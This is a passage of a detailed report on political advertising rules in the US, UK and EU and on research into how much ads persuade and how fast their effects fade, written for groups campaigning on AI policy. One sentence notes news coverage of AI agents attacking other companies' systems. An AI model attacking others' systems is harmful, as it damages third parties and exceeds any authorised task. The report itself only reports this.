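EU Regulation 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers paid messages by or for political actors, and paid messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or "a legislative or regulatory process". The regulation allows these ads, but publishers must label each one as political, name the sponsor and provide a notice with details such as the amount paid and the election or law concerned. Online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if people have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Fines for serious breaches can reach six percent of a company's annual turnover.

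The regulation permits issue ads, but the largest platforms will not sell them in the EU. Google responded to the regulation with a ban that took effect in September 2025, and Meta followed with its own on 6 October. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" in its guide for advertisers, *Prohibiting social issue, electoral and political ads in the EU*. X lists no EU country among those where it sells political ads.

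Google copied the regulation's definition, so an ad's purpose matters. A message that only says superintelligence is dangerous might count as information, whereas a call for a ban is much more clearly meant to influence legislation. Meta's ban is wider. Its guide prohibits ads that merely raise a question, such as "How can we better tackle climate change?", but allows "Watch our film on life in a refugee camp", so an invitation to watch a film about AI might also be allowed. However, Meta may also check the page an ad links to, and a petition below the film could get the ad rejected.

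### One spot in three cities

Suppose a group has a 30-second ad that warns of human extinction and ends with "Tell your government to ban superintelligence". It names no politician, party or bill. The table shows where the group could run it in late 2026.

| Channel | Washington, D.C. | London | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | Stations may accept or refuse | Illegal | Very probably illegal |
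| Facebook and Instagram | Yes, with authorisation and a "Paid for by" line | Yes, with authorisation and a "Paid for by" line | No |
| Google and YouTube | Yes, as an ordinary ad | Yes, as an ordinary ad | No |
| X | Yes, for a certified American buyer | Yes, for a certified British buyer | No |
| TikTok and LinkedIn | No | No | No |
| Public transport | Probably not | Operator may refuse | Operator decides; political label required |
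| Private posters and cinemas | Owner decides | Owner decides | Owner decides; political label required |

The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the German states, bans political, ideological and religious advertising on television and radio. That would leave the Berlin group mostly with posters, cinemas, newspapers and websites that still sell space for political ads.

London offers more options for online ads, but poster and cinema ads there are more restricted than they appear. Transport for London's policy has long let it refuse ads on matters of public controversy. In 2015 Digital Cinema Media, which sells advertising for several large British cinema chains, refused a Church of England film of the Lord's Prayer under a policy against political and religious ads. British advertising standards also forbid ads that cause fear without a justifiable reason. The group would need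 evidence for its extinction claim in case someone complained to the regulator.

Some of these rules would allow a softer script. Combs quoted the narrator of one FLI film as saying that "the most important intelligence is human", which is not a call for legislation. Google would be more likely to accept that film in Berlin without the closing words "regulate AI", but the ad would then no longer include the advertiser's demand.

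No platform, broadcaster or transit authority appears to have publicly refused an ad about AI policy. This is weak evidence that refusals are rare, because a rejected advertiser can often edit and resubmit the ad without publicizing the rejection.

### What the archives record

Harbath and Schiff wrote that Meta keeps issue ads in its Ad Library for seven years. X publishes a report on its political campaigning ads, and Google has an Ads Transparency Center. American stations must keep an online public file on anyone who buys time for a message about a national legislative issue, including the price and schedule. Outsiders can use these records to check a campaign's claims about its spending.

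Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, used Google's archive to study more than 300 online video campaigns. Many of the election ads did not mention AI, so a search for "AI" would have missed them. Searching by buyer helps, but the buyer named on an ad may be a committee funded by another group, and some nonprofits do not have to disclose their donors.

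Europe's public archive of political ads has shrunk since the EU introduced its transparency regulation. Google discontinued its EU political ads report in September 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates EU Political Content Policy For September 2025*, although older ads remain in the Transparency Center for now.

### Where the money can go instead

Rules that stop a group from buying a television slot in London or a Facebook ad in Berlin push its spending towards posters, cinemas and online creators. MIRI's plans to advertise in cinemas and at outdoor sites, and Team Human's use of creators, fit that pattern. But both campaigns also had creative reasons for their choices, and nobody has measured how much AI-policy spending the rules have redirected.

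Paying creators to post does not fully avoid the restrictions on political ads. TikTok applies its political ad ban to paid posts, and LinkedIn banned sponsored political endorsements in October 2025 (Duong, 2025, *LinkedIn joins Meta and Google in ban of political advertisement*). The EU regulation can also cover a video that a campaign pays for. Compliance depends largely on the script. A paid TikTok that only describes the threat from China may comply, while one that also urges Congress to override state AI laws would break TikTok's rules.

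These rules are harder to enforce against creators than against advertisers. When a group buys an ad, the platform takes the payment and can review the ad before it runs. But if a group pays a creator directly, the platform may never learn of the payment unless the creator discloses it, and the payment usually won't appear in the ad archives either.

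## How much a political ad changes opinion

In experiments, a political ad typically moves people's views by zero to about two percentage points. The results near zero come mostly from general elections between a Democrat and a Republican, where most voters can choose by party. Larger effects appear when voters barely know the candidates, or when surveys ask for an opinion minutes after the ad. Nearly all of this research is about candidates, so it is an imperfect guide to ads about AI policy.

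### Campaigning just before a general election

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) is the best-known argument that campaigning hardly changes votes. It pools 40 field experiments and similar studies of real campaigns in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the precise ones. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points. The upper end of that range would mean campaigns persuaded about one voter in 175.

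Only four of the 29 estimates behind the average are for advertising in the usual sense, two for television and two for online ads. The rest are for letters, phone calls, leaflets and visits. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, a single experiment with political mail has roughly 70% of the weight in the average. The two television estimates were −0.4 and 1.2 points, with margins of error of 1.8 and 3.5 points, so neither rules out an effect large enough for a campaign to pay for. Kalla and Broockman guess that television and online ads have no effect either, but they acknowledge that they have less evidence for this.

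Kalla and Broockman then ran nine studies of their own in 2015 and 2016 with Working America's door-to-door canvassers. The canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they planned to vote for, then described the candidates' records. The researchers chose doorstep conversations partly because a voter who talks to a canvasser has certainly received the message, while a television ad may go unseen. Research on turnout also suggests that face-to-face contact has the largest effects. The nine studies increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and their average effect was also zero. A 30-second ad doesn't necessarily have less effect than a canvasser's visit, because an ad can reach the same person a dozen times and a canvasser usually comes once.

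Kalla and Broockman found effects in two rare circumstances. One was when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and opponents worked unusually hard to find voters who disagreed with it. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supports abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, then wrote to tell them that the incumbent did not. The letters moved their votes by 3.9 points. But most people don't answer such surveys, so the method cannot reach many voters. Kalla and Broockman also report that Working America's experiment-based targeting produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in one Senate race.

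The other circumstance was when a campaign contacted voters more than two months before the election and measured the effect immediately. The average effect in these cases was 2.1 percentage points, though the confidence interval just included zero. The few studies that measured again later found no remaining effect.

### The minimal-effects argument

Kalla and Broockman think ads can do very little to persuade voters in a general election. An ad might tell voters something new or make something they already know seem more important. By October, though, voters have heard most of the information they care to remember, and both sides have spent weeks telling them what the election is about. Voters can also go by the candidates' party labels. Most Americans now agree with their party on the issues where they have opinions, so learning another fact usually leads them to the candidate they would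 have picked anyway.

If party labels block persuasion, ads should work better when voters aren't choosing between parties. On ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a policy question, the average effect was 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0), but more than half of those estimates come from one mailing experiment. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, the average effect was 4.5 points (interval −1.4 to 10.4). Kalla and Broockman describe both results as clear effects. That is fair for ballot measures but overstates the evidence for primaries, where the interval includes zero.

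Rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain these results, because random assignment avoids that problem. Saturation is a more serious objection, since a voter's hundredth leaflet may do nothing even if the first had an effect. Kalla and Broockman reply that the vast majority of voters in their canvassing studies had no other persuasive visit, yet the visit still didn't work. But those voters had presumably seen plenty of ads for the same candidates, so the objection still applies, though less strongly.

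Kalla and Broockman's claim is only about the direct effect of contacting people and advertising to them. They do not claim that candidates' positions, news coverage or a campaign's overall message make no difference, and they accept that campaigns can raise turnout.

### Forty-nine presidential ads

Survey experiments can test far more ads, because researchers don't have to buy airtime. For *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two current campaign ads, and a control group watched an ad for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they planned to vote.

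On average, an ad moved viewers' ratings of its target by 0.049 points in the intended direction, equivalent to one viewer in 20 moving one step on the scale. The effect on vote intention was 0.7 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. As in any survey experiment, these effects are probably larger than the same ads would have on people watching at home.

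Coppock and colleagues found little evidence that small average effects hide large effects on particular people, although much of the theory about persuasion assumes that they do. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups worked about as well as those from candidates. Viewers in battleground states, who see far more political advertising, reacted much like everyone else. The same ad worked about equally well when shown in different weeks. Democrats did respond more to Democratic ads than to Republican ones, but Republicans did not respond more to ads from their own party.

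The evidence that effects are uniform is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Coppock and colleagues estimated that individual ads' effects on vote intention typically differed from the 0.7-point average by about two points (the standard deviation), nearly three times the average. Their tests couldn't rule out that chance produced this spread. *Errata*, a later list of corrections, changes one of the paper's p-values from 0.96 to 0.096. This is the probability that chance alone would produce differences in vote intention between groups of viewers at least as large as those observed. A value of 0.96 would give no sign that the groups differed, but 0.096 leaves that question open.

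With about 1,000 people a week in the experiments, a handful of results looked large by chance, including one strongly positive and two negative ones in the autumn. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only those results, theorists would have invented reasons why those ads in those weeks were special. A very strong result for one AI ad in a single small test could also be due to chance.

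Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more ad in a race that already had hundreds of thousands of airings. A whole campaign might have a much larger effect if the effects of individual ads add up, but they could not tell from their data whether this happens.

### Television in races that voters know less about

Political scientists studied whole advertising campaigns in more than 4,500 American races from 2000 to 2018. For each county, they counted how many more broadcast television ads one side ran than the other in the last two months, and compared that lead with the election result.

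Because campaigns choose where to advertise, the researchers also compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. For example, Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania are adjacent and largely rural, but Indiana is in the Pittsburgh market and Cambria is in the Johnstown-Altoona market. In presidential races, the simple comparison suggested that a lead of 100 airings gained a candidate 0.158 points of the vote. Comparing neighbouring counties reduced the estimate to 0.018 points, about a ninth as much.

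The same lead gained more in less prominent races. It gained 0.04 to 0.06 points in Senate races, 0.08 to 0.09 in House races and about 0.35 in races for state treasurer. This fits the idea that ads work by telling people things they don't know. In one large survey, nearly half of respondents could not place their House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, and seeing more ads made this less common. Ads for one office also did little for the party's candidates for other offices, which suggests that ads don't work mainly by bringing the party's supporters to the polls.

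Going from airing far fewer ads than an opponent to airing far more moved the vote by only about half a percentage point in presidential races, one point in Senate races and 1.6 points in races for attorney general. But the researchers estimated that a $2 million advertising advantage in a Senate race would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to have changed the result of several recent contests.

Without random assignment, neighbouring counties could still differ in ways other than advertising. The researchers tested for this by checking whether future advertising appeared to affect current results, and it did not.

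### How much ads differ, and what testing gains

Many campaigns test ads on survey respondents before paying to run them, and usually keep the results private. Swayable, a company that runs such tests, gave researchers its complete archive of 146 experiments on candidate videos from 2018 and 2020. Its clients, which were Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, could not withhold the tests that went badly. The archive is therefore less skewed toward exciting results than published experiments tend to be.

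The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races below the presidential level, by 1.2 points in such races in 2020, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. All three effects were measured immediately after viewing. The 2018 figure may be off, because people in the control group were more likely to answer "no opinion" and those answers were left out of the analysis.

The standard deviations of the ads' effects were 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points. On average, that is about half the size of the average effect, so it is not unusual for an ad to be 50% better or worse than average. To try to predict which ads would do well, the researchers had assistants code hundreds of ads for features such as tone, messenger, emotion and production quality, then compared those ratings with the measured effects. Hardly any feature predicted success in every election, and features that helped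 in 2018 often did not help in 2020. Pushier ads improved candidates' ratings more in both sets of 2020 races, but did not reliably win more votes.

This makes testing ads more useful than having a theory about what makes a good one. Suppose a group makes five ads whose true effects average 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the lower-level races of 2020. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of the five will on average beat the mean by 0.58 points, or 1.16 standard deviations. A group that could identify that ad would persuade 48% more people with the same airtime.

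Real tests sometimes pick the wrong ad. If each ad's result has a standard error of 0.5 points, as large as the true differences between the ads, the expected gain falls to about 0.41 points, or 34%. Even that precision takes about 10,000 respondents per ad on a yes-or-no question. A test on a few hundred people would do little better than picking at random.

In simulations based on the Swayable data, campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million did best when they spent about 10% to 13% of that money on making and testing several versions of an ad. Larger campaigns gained more from testing because they could afford better tests and show the winning ad to more people.

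The simulations assume that differences between ads shrink proportionally outside the survey, so an ad that is twice as persuasive as another in the survey is also twice as persuasive with real audiences. Nobody has checked this with a large number of ads, because that would require a separate field experiment for each one. Some evidence on policy ads, which the Swayable analysis otherwise left out, is encouraging. When researchers retested a set of them six months later, the ads that had done better the first time tended to do better again.

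### Taking political ads away

Another way to measure the effect of a whole campaign is to remove its ads from some people's feeds. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political ads for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The participants were 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For some, Meta replaced every political ad with a non-political one. For others on Facebook, it removed only ads that targeted people using data the advertiser had supplied, such as a list of names. A control group saw its usual feed, which on Facebook contained an average of 23 political ads a week.

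The researchers found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, participation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. They could rule out any change in Trump's favourability larger than 0.024 standard deviations. They also found no detectable effect on these outcomes among Democrats, among Republicans, or among the people who would have seen the most ads.

Part of the reason is that only 26% of the presidential ads that users saw were meant to persuade, while 46% were requests for donations. Campaigns also showed their ads mainly to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer ads than people who had made up their minds. So the experiment measured the effect of the ads that campaigns bought, which may be smaller than the effect persuasion ads could have on a better-chosen audience.

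Allcott and colleagues estimated that seeing all the ads gained the viewers' own party 0.020 net votes per person, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. Switching from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes, so this would be equivalent to one user in 100 switching. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with a return of up to 30 net votes per $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about six for television. The researchers conclude that the ads had a minimal effect on politics overall, but that even a very small effect could have made such cheap ads worth buying.

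Smaller field experiments on online ads are harder to interpret. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital ads across voting precincts, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and found a very small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. When Allcott and colleagues converted the result into votes per thousand impressions, they got −0.4 with a standard error of about 8. An experiment of that size can rule out a very large effect on the election, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the ads were good value.

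### Zero, small and worth buying

| Evidence | What people received | When researchers measured | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | Mostly letters, calls and visits, late in a general election | Near or on election day | 0.13 points; could be zero |
| Coppock and colleagues | One or two presidential ads in a survey | Minutes later | 0.7 points on vote intention; could be zero |
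| Television, 2000 to 2018 | A lead of 100 airings over the opponent | Election result | About 0.02 points for president, 0.35 for state treasurer |
| Swayable archive | One candidate ad in a survey | Minutes later | 0.8 to 2.3 points |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks of political ads on Facebook | After the election | Equivalent to 1 user in 100 switching; could be zero |

These results conflict less than headlines suggest. An experiment that finds "zero" has found an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and in a country with many millions of voters, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point can still be a lot of people. The studies also measure different outcomes. Surveys record people's views before they have had time to forget the ad or hear the other side, while elections take place after both.

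At the 1.2-point effect found in the lower-level races of 2020, if a million people watched such an ad under survey conditions, about 12,000 more of them, on net, would support the candidate straight afterwards. Almost all the others would have the same preference as before, so an ad can be a good purchase even if it looks useless to almost everyone who sees it.

A million impressions in a Facebook feed have a much smaller effect. The broader of Allcott and colleagues' two estimates was 0.35 net votes per thousand impressions. A million impressions would therefore gain 350 net votes, the equivalent of about 175 people switching, though the true number could be zero. That is roughly a seventieth of the survey figure. People scroll past ads, many of these ads asked for money, and most went to supporters. The average user also saw 55 more presidential ads for their own party than for the other,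 and at that rate a million impressions would reach only about 18,000 people.

Whether persuading a few hundred or a few thousand people is worth the money depends on the decision the campaign is trying to influence. That many votes can decide a close Senate race, but a legislator would not notice a shift that small in an ordinary poll on AI regulation.

### From candidates to AI policy

Ads about AI policy probably change opinion more than ads about presidential candidates do. Support for AI regulation among Georgia Republicans suggests that the issue does not yet divide voters neatly by party. Ballot measures are the closest match in Kalla and Broockman's data, because voters choose a policy without a party label, and the average effect there was 3.2 points. Many voters also know little about the details of AI policy, much as they know little about candidates for state treasurer. Ads can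 probably change opinion more on a narrow proposal, such as requiring outside tests before a company releases a model, than on the general question of whether to regulate.

But AI is becoming more like a presidential race. According to the minimal-effects argument, ads stop working once people have heard the arguments in the news and both sides are competing to frame the issue. In 2026 the news has covered AI heavily, including agents attacking other companies' systems and researchers resigning in alarm, and industry groups are advertising against the safety groups. If the White House's opposition to regulation turns AI into a party question, Republican viewers will also have their party's position to guide them. Ads in a quiet state in February may therefore do more than the same ads in October, when they also compete with candidates' ads for viewers' attention.

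An AI campaign with a slogan as broad as "regulate AI" can also end up reaching mostly people who already agree, as the Facebook campaigns did.

A sensible first guess is that a good AI-policy ad would raise agreement by one to three points among people who have just watched it, and by considerably less in the field. There is a real chance it would have no effect, as with three of the four ads in Kalla and Broockman's later experiment on issue ads. This guess covers only agreement. Studies of candidate ads mostly measured votes and ratings, and did not test whether an ad made an issue more important to people. Allcott and colleagues also asked about action, including protests and donations, and found that six weeks of political ads made no detectable difference to it.

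## How quickly the effect of an ad fades

Much of an ad's effect has usually faded by the time voters or legislators act. Researchers call this decay. Political ads on television seem to lose most of their effect within a week or two, though a small part may last longer.

To measure decay, researchers must estimate the effect of the same ads at two or more points in time, with a control group each time. In a survey experiment, they can question the same people again later. In the field, they can start the ads on different dates in different places, or compare people whom pollsters happened to interview one, five or 20 days after the ads ran.

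### The Texas experiment

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let four political scientists help decide when and where its ads would run. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) call this the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio. In 18 of the state's 20 media markets, the researchers randomly chose when the television ads began and how heavily they ran, up to 1,000 gross rating points a week, or about ten exposures per person.

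The main ad showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about his pride in Texas and its recent achievements, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day without mentioning the ads, and surveyed voters again about a month after the television campaign ended.

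In the week the ads ran, every 1,000 GRPs raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points. A week later, the effect of those ads was −0.17 points, practically zero. Other passages of the paper allow for a small effect in the second week. One, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, describes "smaller and statistically equivocal effects a week later" and none after that. The gain had vanished before the March primary. The radio ads had no significant effect, but their volume varied much less between markets, so the experiment was a weaker test of radio.

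FLI's North Carolina budget might buy about 470 GRPs. At the Texas rate, running them all in one week would produce a gain of about 2.2 points, which would be almost gone a week or two later. Spreading them over ten weeks would produce a gain of about 0.2 points at any one time.

Perry's ad may be a poor guide to ads about AI, though. It gave voters a good feeling about a governor they already knew, and the effects of an ad that teaches people something new could last longer. Gerber and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the experiment in other settings. *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* reports a large field experiment in the 2014 Texas governor's race. The experiment combined several kinds of outreach and found some lasting effects on attitudes toward the candidate who paid for it.

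### Day by day in the 2000 presidential race

The Texas researchers grouped their ads by week, so they could not tell whether an effect lasted one day or six. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, measured timing more precisely. They matched about 12,000 telephone interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the Bush and Gore ads that had run in each person's television market up to the day of the interview. The ads were not randomly assigned, so the researchers adjusted for things like party, the county's previous vote and the week of the interview. As a check, they looked at the 7% of people who said they watched no television news, and found no detectable effect.

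Per viewing, ads that ran on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of ads from the previous six weeks. Hill and colleagues fitted several curves to the data to estimate the half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half. The half-life was 11 days with an exponential curve, which falls by the same percentage every day, and two days with a power curve, which drops steeply and then flattens out. Their overall estimate is about four days. They preferred the curves that flatten out, but those fitted only slightly better, so the half-life is quite uncertain.

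About 5% to 10% of an ad's effect remained six weeks later, depending on the decay curve used. But in Washington Monthly (2012), the political scientist John Sides quoted an earlier draft as finding that almost all of the effect was gone by the end of the second week.

Ads for lower offices had a larger immediate effect than presidential ads, but it faded faster. Among about 3,000 people in five Midwestern states in 2006, the effect had a half-life of one or two days, and hardly any of it was left after five. A candidate for governor, Senate or House who ran two ads a day to the opponent's one gained about 2.5 points on the same day, compared with 0.5 points for a presidential candidate who did the same. Few of the lower-level races had much advertising in the early weeks, so Hill and colleagues could have missed a small lasting effect.

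They also simulated six weeks of that two-to-one lead. In the presidential race, the final week's ads added 1.9 points and the previous five weeks' ads together added 2.1, though the effect of those earlier ads could be close to zero. In the lower-level races, the final week added 4.9 points and the previous five added 0.03.

Short-lived changes in opinion still affected votes. When Hill and colleagues used county election results instead of interviews, ads from the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as earlier ones. They concluded that votes in lower-level races can be "rented in these elections but not bought". Their example is Meg Whitman, who outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million in the 2010 race for governor of California. She advertised mostly in the summer, led until mid-September and lost. One race is weak evidence, since she may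 have lost for other reasons.

### A simple model of decay

A simple rule captures most of this. This week's effect equals a retained share of last week's effect plus the effect of this week's ads:

effect this week = (retained share × effect last week) + effect of this week's ads

Marketing researchers have used models of this kind since the 1960s, treating advertising as an addition to a stock of goodwill that wears away.

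If the effect of an ad halves each week, the effect of a single burst of ads that starts at one point falls to 0.5 points after one week, 0.25 after two, 0.125 after three and about 0.06 after four. If a group buys the same amount of advertising every week, the effect is 1 point in the first week, 1.5 in the second, 1.75 in the third and about 1.9 in the fourth. It levels off at two points, because by then each week's ads only replace what has faded. When the ads stop, the effect again halves each week.

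With steady spending, the ceiling on the total effect is one week's effect divided by the share lost each week. If one week's effect is one point, the ceiling is one point when viewers retain nothing from week to week and five points when they retain 80%.

For the 2000 presidential race, it is reasonable to guess that half of an ad's effect remained after each week. With steady advertising over a six-week campaign, the first five weeks would then add about as much to the final effect as the last week, which is roughly what Hill and colleagues found. For the lower-level races, the share remaining after a week would have to be close to zero.

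Other kinds of persuasion fade at very different speeds. Tappin and Hewitt told Americans where the parties stood on five policy issues, then surveyed them again. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured how warmly people felt toward the other party after a five-minute chat with an AI posing as one of its supporters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI model tried to change people's opinions. The last column of the table converts each result into a weekly retained share, assuming it stays constant.

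| Treatment | Time to second survey | Share of effect left | Implied weekly retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party positions, Tappin and Hewitt | 3 days | About 50% | About 20% |
| Chat with a supporter of the other party, *Synthetic Contact* | 1 week | About 21% | About 21% |
| Persuasive AI conversation, *Levers* | 1 month | 36% to 42% | About 80% |
| Persuasive AI conversation, *AI out-persuades* | 5 to 10 months | About 15% | About 96% |

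The implied share rises with the length of the wait, so it probably isn't constant. Much of an effect seems to fade in the first days and the rest slowly, as in the flattening curves that Hill and colleagues preferred. The table can't prove this because the treatments differ too much. A conversation, for example, demands far more thought than a 30-second ad. In the last study, the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 over the same wait.

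Length and argument may help a message's effect last. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading an opinion article moved people by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect lasted at least a month. *Dynamic Persuasion* found that the effect of a short article or video clip could last up to a week.

### Why effects fade

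Forgetting is the simplest explanation. Many people have no stored opinion on a question, so when a pollster asks, they form one from whatever comes to mind. An ad affects that answer only while they can easily recall its content. Other people judge a message as they hear it and can remember that judgment after forgetting the ad. Hill and colleagues think the first process is more common and produces the large, brief effects, while the second produces the small, lasting ones.

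Gerber and colleagues interpret the Texas result similarly. They think the ads primed voters, meaning that voters briefly gave more weight to what the ads brought up. If forgetting is the main cause, a campaign should advertise just before the decision and repeat its ads. It could also try to make viewers think. In one experiment on urban growth that Hill and colleagues review, the effect of strong arguments had mostly faded after 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoyed thinking arguments through.

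A viewer may also remember the ad but return to an earlier view under the influence of party, friends and daily experience. Reports of casualties in Iraq lowered American support for the war, but Hill and colleagues interpret one study as showing that about half of the drop had reversed within a month. A reminder does little to prevent this kind of decay. The campaign would do better to target people without settled views, or to persuade politicians and others whom viewers trust to repeat the message after the ads end.

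Counter-messages can also erase an ad's effect. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, since a rival can respond by buying its own ads. A campaign facing a rival should save money for a reply or run its ads too late for the other side to answer. A safety group has more reason to worry about this in a state where Build American AI is also advertising.

Rival ads cannot explain all of the decay in the 2000 race. Hill and colleagues measured each side's daily advertising lead, which already accounts for the other side's ads, and old leads still mattered much less than new ones. They could not distinguish forgetting from a return to earlier views, because both would look the same in a poll.

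### A vote on a known date

Suppose a group can afford eight weeks of ads, each week of ads adds one point of support while it runs, and the public votes on an AI ballot measure at the end of the eighth week. Half of the remaining effect fades each week. Spending evenly gives the group about two points on voting day. Spending everything in the last week gives it eight points, and spending everything in the first week gives it 0.06.

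Eight points is too optimistic, because extra ads usually have less effect than the first ones. If doubling the effect takes four times as many ads, the last-week burst yields 2.8 points and spending evenly still yields two. The best plan is then to quadruple spending each week, which puts about three quarters of the money into the last week and yields about 3.3 points.

*Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests*, by Acharya, Grillo and colleagues, models two candidates competing for a popularity lead that decays. Without decay, both would spread their money evenly, but the faster the lead decays, the more steeply both raise their spending as the election approaches. In the model, candidates who expected to lose half of a lead every week would at least double their spending weekly. In 601 American races from 2000 to 2014, the typical candidate raised television spending by only 16% a week.

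Acharya and colleagues infer that most candidates behave as if a lead shrinks by less than 25% a week. Candidates may be wrong about this, or they may have other reasons to start early. Early ads can impress donors, discourage challengers and reach people who vote before election day.

Ads are harder to time for a legislative vote than for an election because committees postpone bills. Legislators also need to notice public opinion before they vote, so a burst of ads in the final days may come too late to influence them. A group trying to influence a bill could save most of its money until a hearing is scheduled and then advertise up to the vote. FLI launched its campaign in February 2026, about nine months before the midterms. Unless it kept advertising, almost none of the initial effect would have survived until November, though the ads might have affected state bills that spring.

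### Opinion over several years

A group that wants to change opinion over years has no final week in which to concentrate its ads. In the simple model, a given amount of advertising produces the same total effect over time whenever it runs, so diminishing returns make a steady schedule the better choice. Some marketing researchers instead recommend pulsing, which means running short, intense bursts of ads with none in between. That makes sense if a steady schedule would spread the ads too thinly for people to notice them.

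Hill and colleagues argue that constant communication can sustain a short-lived effect indefinitely, but this requires continued spending. Florida's anti-smoking campaign is a test of what happens when the ads stop. The effect of an issue ad may fade very quickly, since the one clear effect in Kalla and Broockman's television experiment was gone within a day. A cost per persuaded person therefore means little unless it is reported with how long after the ad the effect was measured.

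The case for a long campaign is much stronger if a small part of each week's effect never fades. Suppose 5% is permanent and the rest halves every week. After a year of ads worth one point a week, the temporary part would have levelled off at 1.9 points and the permanent part would have grown to 2.6. If the ads then stopped, those 2.6 points would remain, whereas the whole effect would fade if none of it were permanent.

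There is little evidence on which of these is closer to the truth for AI. The 5% to 10% in Hill and colleagues' study remained after six weeks and may have kept shrinking. That figure comes from a presidential race, and they found no lasting effect in lower-level races.

A single burst of ads is a poor way to find out how much of the effect lasts. If the burst moved opinion by two points and 5% of that lasted, the remaining difference would be 0.1 points, and measuring to within 0.1 points takes nearly two million people in each group. If a campaign ran steady ads for a year and compared the households that received them with similar households that never did, a few thousand people in each group would be enough to detect a lasting difference of two or three points.

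## When issue advertising works on questions people rarely think about

Ads should change more minds on a question people have hardly considered than on one they have argued about for years. On obscure questions, viewers tend to hold weak opinions, neither party has claimed a side, and often only one side is advertising. Results from elections and ballot measures fit this fairly well. The evidence on televised issue ads is thinner, because it comes from one experiment, and at least one of its two topics was well known. AI was probably an obscure question a few years ago, but by the end of 2026 only parts of it still were.

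### Why weak opinions move more easily

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller described three steps by which people form and report opinions. First, they receive a message, meaning they notice and understand it. Second, they accept it unless they know enough to see that it clashes with their values or their party. Accepted messages stay in memory as "considerations", or reasons to lean one way or the other. Third, when a pollster asks a question, people answer from the considerations that come to mind most easily, often the most recent ones.

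Suppose someone has only four considerations about a policy, two on each side, and answers a pollster by drawing one at random. This person has a 50% chance of supporting the policy. An ad that adds one consideration in favour raises that chance to three in five, or 60%. Someone who has followed the issue for years might have 40 considerations, 20 on each side. The same ad would raise that person's chance to 21 in 41, or about 51%.

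People who ignore an issue tend to accept the messages they receive about it, but they miss most of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inattentive people receive 10% of messages and accept 90% of those, so they accept 9% of all messages. Very attentive people might receive 90% and accept 20% of those, which is 18% of the total. People in between might receive half and accept 60% of those, which is 30%. Zaller thought this was why moderately attentive people often change their minds the most. A television spot interrupts a programme that people chose for other reasons, so it can reach viewers who would never read an article on the subject. If it raised the share of messages that inattentive people receive from 10% to 50%, and they still accepted 90% of those, they would accept 45% of all messages, more than any other group.

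A party label makes people less likely to accept a message from the other side, because it helps them recognise the source. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders of both parties supported the war, Americans who followed politics closely were more likely to support it, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970 the leaders disagreed about the war, and the views of attentive liberals and conservatives had diverged.

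### What the four television ads did

Kalla and Broockman's *Online Appendix* describes the only field experiment that bears directly on this. National immigrant-rights and LGBTQ organizations paid for the ads and chose where they ran. The voters lived in California, Colorado, Michigan, North Carolina, Tennessee and Wisconsin, and answered a first survey in February 2020. The ads aired from 2 to 23 March, and just over 60% of voters in each group saw theirs at least once, typically about a dozen times.

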